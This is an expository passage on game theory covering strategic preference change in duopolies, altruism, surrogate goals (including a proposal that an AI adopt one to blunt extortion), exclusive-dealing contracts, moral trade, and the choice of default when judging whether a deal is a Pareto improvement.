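Cooperative preferences help because they make the other prisoner cooperate. Aggressive preferences can help too, by making a rival retreat. Take the two firms that compete on quantity and earn 16 each. Suppose firm 1 comes to value output for its own sake, so that it maximises its profit plus s for every unit it makes. Firm 2 sees this and still cares only about profit. Their best replies are

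q₁ = (12 + s − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2

and both hold when firm 1 makes 4 + 2s/3 units and firm 2 makes 4 − s/3. Firm 1's true profit is then

16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9

which is highest at s = 3. Firm 1 makes 6 units and earns 18, while firm 2 makes 3 and earns 9. These are the same profits as when firm 1 builds its plant first, so a visible taste for output can take the place of the plant.

A firm in this position always gains from having some preference for output as well as profit. Near its most profitable output, the firm loses almost nothing by making slightly too much, because its profit curve is flat there. Its rival responds by cutting output slightly, which gains the firm much more than it lost by overproducing.

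Firm 2 can reason in the same way. If firm 2 adds s₂ per unit to its own objective, firm 1's best choice is to add 3 − s₂/4, so each firm's choice is best given the other's when both add 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the price falls from 4 to 2.4, and each earns 11.52 instead of 16. The table shows the true profits if each firm can add only 2.4 or nothing.

| True profits | Firm 2 adds nothing | Firm 2 adds 2.4 per unit |
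|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adds nothing** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1 adds 2.4 per unit** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the firms choose preferences. Both end up worse off even by their new goals. Each now scores 11.52 + 2.4 × 4.8 = 23.04 by those goals, but would have scored 25.6 at the old outputs of 4 units each.

A firm's owners can get the effect of changing their own preferences by hiring managers with different ones. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, 1987) studies owners who publicly choose how much to reward their managers for profit and how much for sales. A manager paid partly for sales acts as though production cost less than it does, and so produces more. When firms compete on quantity, each owner gives some reward for sales, and both earn less profit than if both had rewarded profit alone.

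When firms compete on price, the incentive reverses. Each owner wants a manager who is less keen to sell and will therefore charge more, because the rival will respond by raising its own price. In the price duopoly from earlier, one owner acting alone would have its manager treat each unit sold as if it cost about 0.54. The two firms then earn the same as when one of them commits to its price first. If both owners do this, each chooses a fictitious cost of about 0.55, and both firms charge 4.36 and earn 33.32, compared with 32 if both managers maximised profit. Changing the managers' objectives therefore benefits both owners here, although it hurts both in the other market.

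### Altruism that leaves everyone worse off

Aggressive preferences can leave everyone worse off. Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark (1988) showed in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that greater altruism can too, partly because altruists find it hard to carry out the punishments that keep other people honest.

Suppose a parent can invest in a child's business, and the child can then work or idle. If the child idles, the parent can close the business and recover some of the money, or leave it open.

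| What happens | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| The parent doesn't invest | 0 | 0 |
| The parent invests and the child works | 3 | 3 |
| The child idles and the parent closes the business | −1 | −4 |
| The child idles and the parent lets it go | −3 | 5 |

A selfish parent would close the business, because −1 is better than −3. The child knows this and works, so the parent invests and both get 3.

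Now suppose the parent comes to value each unit of the child's payoff at half a unit of their own. If the child idles, closing the business is now worth −1 − 2 = −3 to the parent, and tolerating the idleness is worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5. The parent would therefore tolerate it, and the child would idle because they expect this. Since the parent prefers 0 to −0.5, they don't invest, and both get 0 instead of 3. The parent is worse off by both the old preferences and the new ones, under which investing with a hard-working child would be worth 4.5.

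More altruism doesn't restore the good outcome. When the parent's weight on the child's payoff is below 2/9, the parent would still close the business if the child idled, so a little altruism does no harm. Between 2/9 and 3/5, the parent doesn't invest. Above 3/5, the parent invests knowing that the child will idle, which leaves the parent with −3 and the child with 5. The parent needs a way to be strict when the time comes, such as having the loan made by a bank that can't forgive it.

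### Changes that nobody sees

All these effects depend on other agents noticing the change and reacting to it. Suppose firm 1 acquires the taste for output with s = 3 but firm 2 doesn't know. Firm 2 goes on making 4 units, and firm 1 makes (12 + 3 − 4)/2 = 5.5. The price falls to 2.5 and firm 1 earns 13.75, which is 2.25 less than it would have earned without the taste. More generally, in any game played once, an agent that already makes its best reply can't gain by changing its preferences if nobody else can detect the change.

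Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, reached a parallel conclusion about preferences that nobody chooses. In their model, people are randomly paired to play a game. They act on their own preferences, but material payoffs, which may differ from those preferences, determine which preferences spread. When people can't observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Someone whose unusual preferences lead to a poor reply earns less than others, and opponents who can't see those preferences don't respond to them in a way that makes up the loss.

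Secrecy thus removes both the good and the bad effects, returning the two quantity-setting firms to 16 each and the prisoners to mutual confession.

Dekel and colleagues found that a stable outcome must be efficient when people can observe each other's preferences perfectly. In the duopoly, visible changes cost both firms 4.48, but those firms could add only a bonus on output, while the evolutionary model allows any preferences. If an outcome is inefficient, newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes, for example, can behave like everyone else when they meet an incumbent and do something better when they meet each other. They then earn more than the incumbents and spread. The harm in the duopoly therefore comes partly from the narrow choice of new preferences, and firms could avoid it if they could make their taste for output depend on the rival's.

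For outcomes in which nobody randomises, the conclusions for perfect observation mostly hold when observation is almost perfect, and those for no observation mostly hold when it is almost absent. However, even a very small chance of observing the other's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise be stable.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can also change its preferences to make threats against it less harmful. Tobias Baumann, who studies how advanced AI might cause severe suffering, has proposed that an AI system adopt a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that doesn't interfere with its original ones. For example, the system might come to hate platinum balls of one particular size. Someone who wants to extort something from it can then threaten to make such a ball instead of threatening what it originally cared about. If the threat fails and the threatener carries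 it out, the result is a platinum ball rather than damage to the system's original goals.

The example of the founder who demanded $5 from the investor, and could spend $1 to do $6 of damage, shows when this helps. Suppose the investor refuses one time in five. Suppose also that the investor can come to dislike an ugly flag as much as losing $6, that the founder can see this change, and that flying the flag costs the founder $0.90.

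| Expected result | Founder | Investor, by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Founder threatens the property | +$3.80 | −$5.20 |
| Founder threatens to fly the flag | +$3.82 | −$4.00 |

The founder does slightly better by threatening to fly the flag, and the investor avoids the $1.20 of expected damage. The investor still pays $5 four times in five, so the surrogate goal makes threats less destructive but no less profitable.

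For neither to lose, the investor must react to the new threat exactly as they would to the old one. If the investor gave in less often, the founder would go back to threatening the property, and if they gave in more often, the extra payments could outweigh the damage avoided. The founder must also believe that the investor really minds the flag. If the founder discovers that the investor is only pretending, the investor faces the original threat again.

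The surrogate must also be a substitute for the original target, not an addition to it. If the investor minded the two harms separately, the founder could threaten both at once, and the investor would hand over all $10 to avoid what feels like a loss of $12. So the investor should regard both harms together as no worse than either one alone.

Finally, carrying out the new threat should cost the founder slightly less than carrying out the old one, so that the founder prefers it, but not so much less that the founder starts making threats they would not otherwise have made. Suppose the investor refuses nine times in ten. Threatening the property then has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.40 to the founder, who therefore leaves the investor alone. If flying the flag cost only $0.50, the threat would be worth $0.05, so the founder would start making it and the investor would lose $0.50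 on average instead of nothing.

When these conditions hold, a surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement, like the one the parliaments arranged. However, one party can sometimes make this improvement alone, as the owner of the thieving robot did.

The change is beneficial only when judged by the original preferences. Once the investor hates the flag, seeing it fly feels as bad as losing $6, so by the new preferences a failed threat does as much harm as before. This isn't a problem for a parliament that instructs a commission or a designer who builds a machine, because they never acquire the new goal. An agent that changes itself has to decide to do so while it still doesn't care about the flag.

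## People outside the contract and defaults made worse on purpose

Paying the founder leaves the investor better off than if the founder carried out the threat, but worse off than if the founder had never made it. Other deals look good because the people they harm are not party to them. In both cases everyone who accepts the deal gains by some comparison, but the deal counts as a Pareto improvement only if one ignores the people outside it or picks a convenient default.

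### A cartel and its customers

If the two firms that compete on quantity sign a binding agreement to produce 6 units in total instead of 8, the price rises from 4 to 6 and each firm earns 18 instead of 16.

Economists measure how much customers benefit by *consumers' surplus*, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Here it is half the quantity sold times the gap between 12 and the price. The agreement cuts it from ½ × 8 × 8 = 32 to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18, so customers lose 14, while the firms together gain 4.

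This contract is as sound for the firms as the agreement to stay silent is for the prisoners. Its only flaw is that it harms people who had no say in it.

### A penalty that a rival pays

The outsider may be a firm that hasn't entered the market yet. Some sellers ask customers to sign long contracts with a penalty for buying elsewhere. The legal scholars Richard Posner and Robert Bork doubted that such contracts could protect a monopoly, because a buyer would demand compensation for giving up the chance to buy from a cheaper supplier. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton replied in 1987 that the buyer is compensated at the rival's expense.

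The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give an example, scaled up here to dollars. A buyer needs one machine, which is worth $100 to them and costs the current seller $50 to make. A rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Without a contract, a rival with a cost below $50 enters and wins the sale at $50, and otherwise the seller charges $100. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay the seller either $75 for the machine or a $50 penalty for buying elsewhere. A rival then has to charge $25 or less to win the sale, so it enters only if its cost is below $25.

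| Expected gain | No contract | Contract with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Seller | $25.00 | $31.25 |
| Rival | $12.50 | $3.13 |
| Total | $62.50 | $59.38 |

The buyer only breaks even under those terms, but with a price of $72 and a penalty of $47, the buyer and the seller each gain about $3. They receive most of what the rival loses. The rest is wasted, because a rival that could make the machine for $30 stays out while the seller makes it for $50.

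Bolton (1986), in *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, compares the penalty to an entry fee. The buyer and seller set it without knowing the rival's cost, just as a monopolist sets a price without knowing what each customer would pay, so they sometimes set it too high and keep out a more efficient rival. If they could observe the rival's cost and write it into the contract, they could take the rival's whole profit without keeping out any more efficient firm.

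The buyer and seller could also lower the penalty later. When a rival with a cost of $40 turns up, the seller can cut the penalty to $33 and let the rival sell at $42. The buyer still pays $75, the seller gets $33 instead of a $25 profit, and the rival makes $2. Spier and Whinston (1995) found that renegotiation alone undoes Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result returns if the model also includes investment and the rival has market power. *Exclusive dealing in decentralized markets* (2018) objects that Aghion and Bolton allow for only one potential rival. When there are many, and each has to recover a cost of entry, a penalty discourages the entry that the buyer and seller hoped to profit from. In that model, they include a penalty only when there would otherwise be too much entry, and it then raises total welfare. So a penalty clause doesn't by itself show that the deal is wasteful,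 though the rival that pays it still loses.

### Buyers who sign separately

With several customers, those who sign can themselves end up worse off. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, consider a rival that can cover its costs only if it serves enough customers. In one example with 100 customers, 90 signatures are enough to keep the rival out. Without the rival, the seller earns 10 more from each customer, and each customer loses 14 to the higher price.

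Suppose the seller approaches all the customers at once and offers each 1 unit for a promise not to buy from anyone else. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects the rival to stay away, so she would face the high price either way and gets the 1 unit only by signing. If all the customers expect this, they all sign, and each ends up 13 worse off than if everyone had refused, because each signature helps keep the rival away from the other customers. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

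If the seller approaches the customers one at a time and in public, signing can be the only equilibrium. Buying 90 signatures at 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the seller would earn. But suppose 70 customers have signed. The seller would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures it needs, because keeping the rival out would earn it 300 from the 30 customers who haven't signed. Ten of those 30 can therefore refuse without changing the outcome. The next ten customers approached know this, so they sign for nothing. The same reasoning extends back to the first customer, so the seller pays nothing for any signature. It gains 1,000 and the customers lose 1,400.

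Rasmusen and colleagues expect exclusion to fail where customers can easily talk to each other, since they all prefer that everyone refuse. An experiment in Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2009) partly supports this. Communication made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms. But when buyers could communicate, letting the seller offer them different terms made exclusion more likely. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (2016) shows that dividing the buyers this way fails if they can't see each other's offers and hold plausible beliefs about them.

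A seller can lock in buyers more easily when they compete with each other. Simpson and Wickelgren find that the seller can put these buyers in a prisoner's dilemma even if the rival could profitably serve a single customer. A shop that refuses the contract loses business to shops that took the discount for signing, so they all sign, although they would pay less in the long run if they all refused.

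Replying to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusion is normally too expensive and works only under limited conditions. One such condition, that no single buyer affects whether a rival enters, may be common in consumer markets. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, find that under this condition fees for leaving a supplier can keep out a rival, however efficient, and that banning the fees benefits consumers.

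### What a refusal is worth

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives a general condition for when such contracts waste value. One party makes public, binding offers to several others, and each accepts if it does at least as well as by refusing while the rest accept. The party making the offers pays no more than it must, so its profit is

the total gain of everyone in the deal − the sum of what each would get by refusing alone

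If what each person gets by refusing an offer doesn't depend on what the others sign, the offers that maximise the proposer's profit also maximise the total gain. If it does depend on that, the proposer has a reason to make refusing worse, even if doing so reduces the total gain.

In the example with 100 customers, the total gain is 1,400 if nobody signs and 1,000 if everyone does. A customer who refuses gets 14 if the others also refuse, but nothing if they all sign. Leaving out any token payments, the seller's profit is therefore 1,400 − 1,400 = 0 if nobody signs and 1,000 − 0 = 1,000 if everyone does.

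Segal also shows which way the distortion runs, provided that the total gain depends only on the total amount traded and that everyone trades in the same increments. If each signature hurts those who refuse, there will be too many signatures, or at best the right number. This applies to exclusive contracts, and to takeovers by a raider who would loot the company, where shareholders sell to avoid being left with the remaining shares. If each signature helps those who refuse, there will be too few. For example, when a struggling company asks its creditors to swap debt for shares, a creditor who holds out benefits from the others' concessions.

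This kind of efficiency concerns only the parties to the contracts. When a firm tries to buy up its competitors, each competitor gains by staying independent while the others sell, so fewer sell than would maximise the industry's profits. Segal notes that calling this outcome inefficient has no moral force, because this measure of efficiency ignores consumers. The customers of the two-firm cartel would likewise be better off if the firms failed to maximise their joint profits.

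An efficient contract can also be bad for nearly everyone who signs it. Segal shows that if whoever makes the offers can tie each person's terms to everyone else's answers, they will choose the efficient outcome and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. In the example, the seller could promise to let the rival in if all 100 customers pay 14 each, and to hold the other 99 to exclusive contracts if one refuses. A customer who refused alone would face the high price, so each may as well pay. The rival enters and the outcome is efficient, but the seller collects 1,400 and the customers lose everything they stood to gain from competition.

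### Paying someone to stop

Customers could buy off the cartel in the same way. They would lose 14 from it and the firms would gain 4, so if customers paid the firms 9 to abandon the plan, each side would be 5 better off than under the cartel. But customers would be 9 worse off than if the firms had never planned a cartel, and the payment would give other firms a reason to plan one.

The structure is clearer in a simple threat. Suppose one party can destroy something worth 5 units to another, losing 1 unit itself. It binds itself to do so unless the other gives it 3 units.

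| | Threatening party | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | +3 | −3 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −1 | −5 |

Once the threat is in place, paying makes the threatening party 4 units better off than destruction would, and the target 2 units better off. A mediator who arrived at that point could honestly recommend payment as a Pareto improvement. Compared with no threat, though, the payment only moves 3 units from the target to the threatening party. Since the threat is itself a commitment, it makes sense to judge the threat and the payment together, and together they are not a Pareto improvement.

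### Moral trade and what would have happened anyway

People can profit from a worse default without announcing a threat. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) discusses trades that people can make because their moral views differ. In one, Victoria, a vegetarian, gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who cares more about poverty than about animals, gives up meat. In another, Rebecca and Christopher, who were about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign, both give the money to Oxfam instead.

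Ord measures gains against what would have happened without the trade, so the parties need two kinds of trust. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal, which receipts, repeated dealings or money held as a bond can support. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. A greengrocer clearly wouldn't have given the vegetables away, but Paul might have been about to give up meat, and even he may not know whether he was. Ord thinks contract law can't help with counterfactual trust, and that long agreements make the problem worse. He expects it to be smallest in short deals between friends, or between people known to be honest.

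Ord doesn't discuss people feigning strong views, but the gun control deal shows why someone might. Suppose Rebecca values $1,000 for gun rights at 3, $1,000 for gun control at −3 and $1,000 for Oxfam at 2. If Christopher would have funded gun control without the deal, it takes her from 3 − 3 = 0 to 2 + 2 = 4. If he only pretended to care about guns and would have given to Oxfam anyway, the deal moves her donation to Oxfam without changing his, and she drops from 3 + 2 = 5 to 4.

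Ord describes a website called Repledge that would have made this pretence riskier. It was meant to match donations to the two main American parties against each other, send the matched money to charity, and give any surplus to the party with more support. Someone who pledged insincerely might then have ended up funding that party. The site closed before it arranged any trades, apparently over legal questions.

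Ord does consider people who actually make the default worse, such as someone who doesn't care about animals and starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed their offers did more harm than good would stop making them. This is a good answer for Victoria, who cares about every animal and so counts the harm her offers encourage elsewhere, but it works less well for a family paying a ransom, since the next kidnapping will probably happen to someone else.

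Moral trades also affect outsiders. In 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested American states swapped votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, partly to help defeat George W. Bush, whose supporters had good reason to object. Ord accepts that trades can make things worse by other people's moral views but thinks the benefits will usually be larger. The strict Pareto test doesn't allow benefits to some people to outweigh harms to others. If it counts everyone's moral preferences, even trading a steak for a bottle of wine fails, because Victoria objects to the steak. To be usable, the test has to leave out some preferences, and expected utilities don't determine which ones.

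### Three candidates for the default

How far a deal depends on its default is clearest when the same payment of 3 appears in different settings.

- A saboteur destroys something worth 5 to its owner, at a cost of 1, unless the owner pays.
- A factory gains 1 by dumping waste that costs a fishery 5, and stops if the fishery pays.
- A sailor would happily tow in a neighbour's drifting boat for nothing, which is worth 5 to the neighbour and 1 to the sailor, but swears not to help unless the neighbour pays.

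The table shows what each pair gains from the payment, with the person who receives it first.

| Default | Saboteur and owner | Factory and fishery | Sailor and neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | +3, −3 | +3, −3 | +4, +2 |
| Equilibrium without commitment | +3, −3 | +2, +2 | +3, −3 |
| Threatened outcome | +4, +2 | +2, +2 | +4, +2 |

If the default is the threatened outcome, all three payments pass. Nash used this default in a 1953 paper on bargaining, where each player first commits to a threat and the two then divide the gain from not carrying the threats out. It may be useful for predicting what people who can make binding threats will agree to, but it is a poor test of whether that power makes them better off, because a party can make almost any demand pass by threatening something worse.

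In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argued that bargaining should start close to where each person would be without any interaction. A fair bargain may not build on advantages that someone gained by leaving others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. He also argued that people who accept terms only under coercion have no reason to keep to them once the coercion stops. By this standard, neither the saboteur nor the factory should get anything, but the sailor's oath is acceptable because the neighbour would have lost the boat if nobody had been around.

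In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan started instead from the balance that people reach when they take and defend what they can without any agreement. That is close to the equilibrium without commitment, which rules out the saboteur and the sailor but allows the factory. Of the three defaults, it is the best for judging a commitment, because it removes only the commitment. But it takes existing power for granted, so a slave who buys freedom counts as making a fair trade. It also gives no single answer when there are several equilibria. For example, a customer who signs an exclusive contract has lost 14 if the default is that nobody signs, but nothing if the default is that everyone does.

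An agent that can change its own preferences can also manipulate this default. Suppose the saboteur makes itself enjoy destruction, so that it gains 1 from destroying the owner's property instead of losing 1. It would now destroy the property without any commitment, just as the factory would dump its waste, and a payment of 3 to stop appears to leave each side better off by 2. Calculating the default from the saboteur's earlier preferences reveals the manipulation, but the owner would first have to learn what those were.
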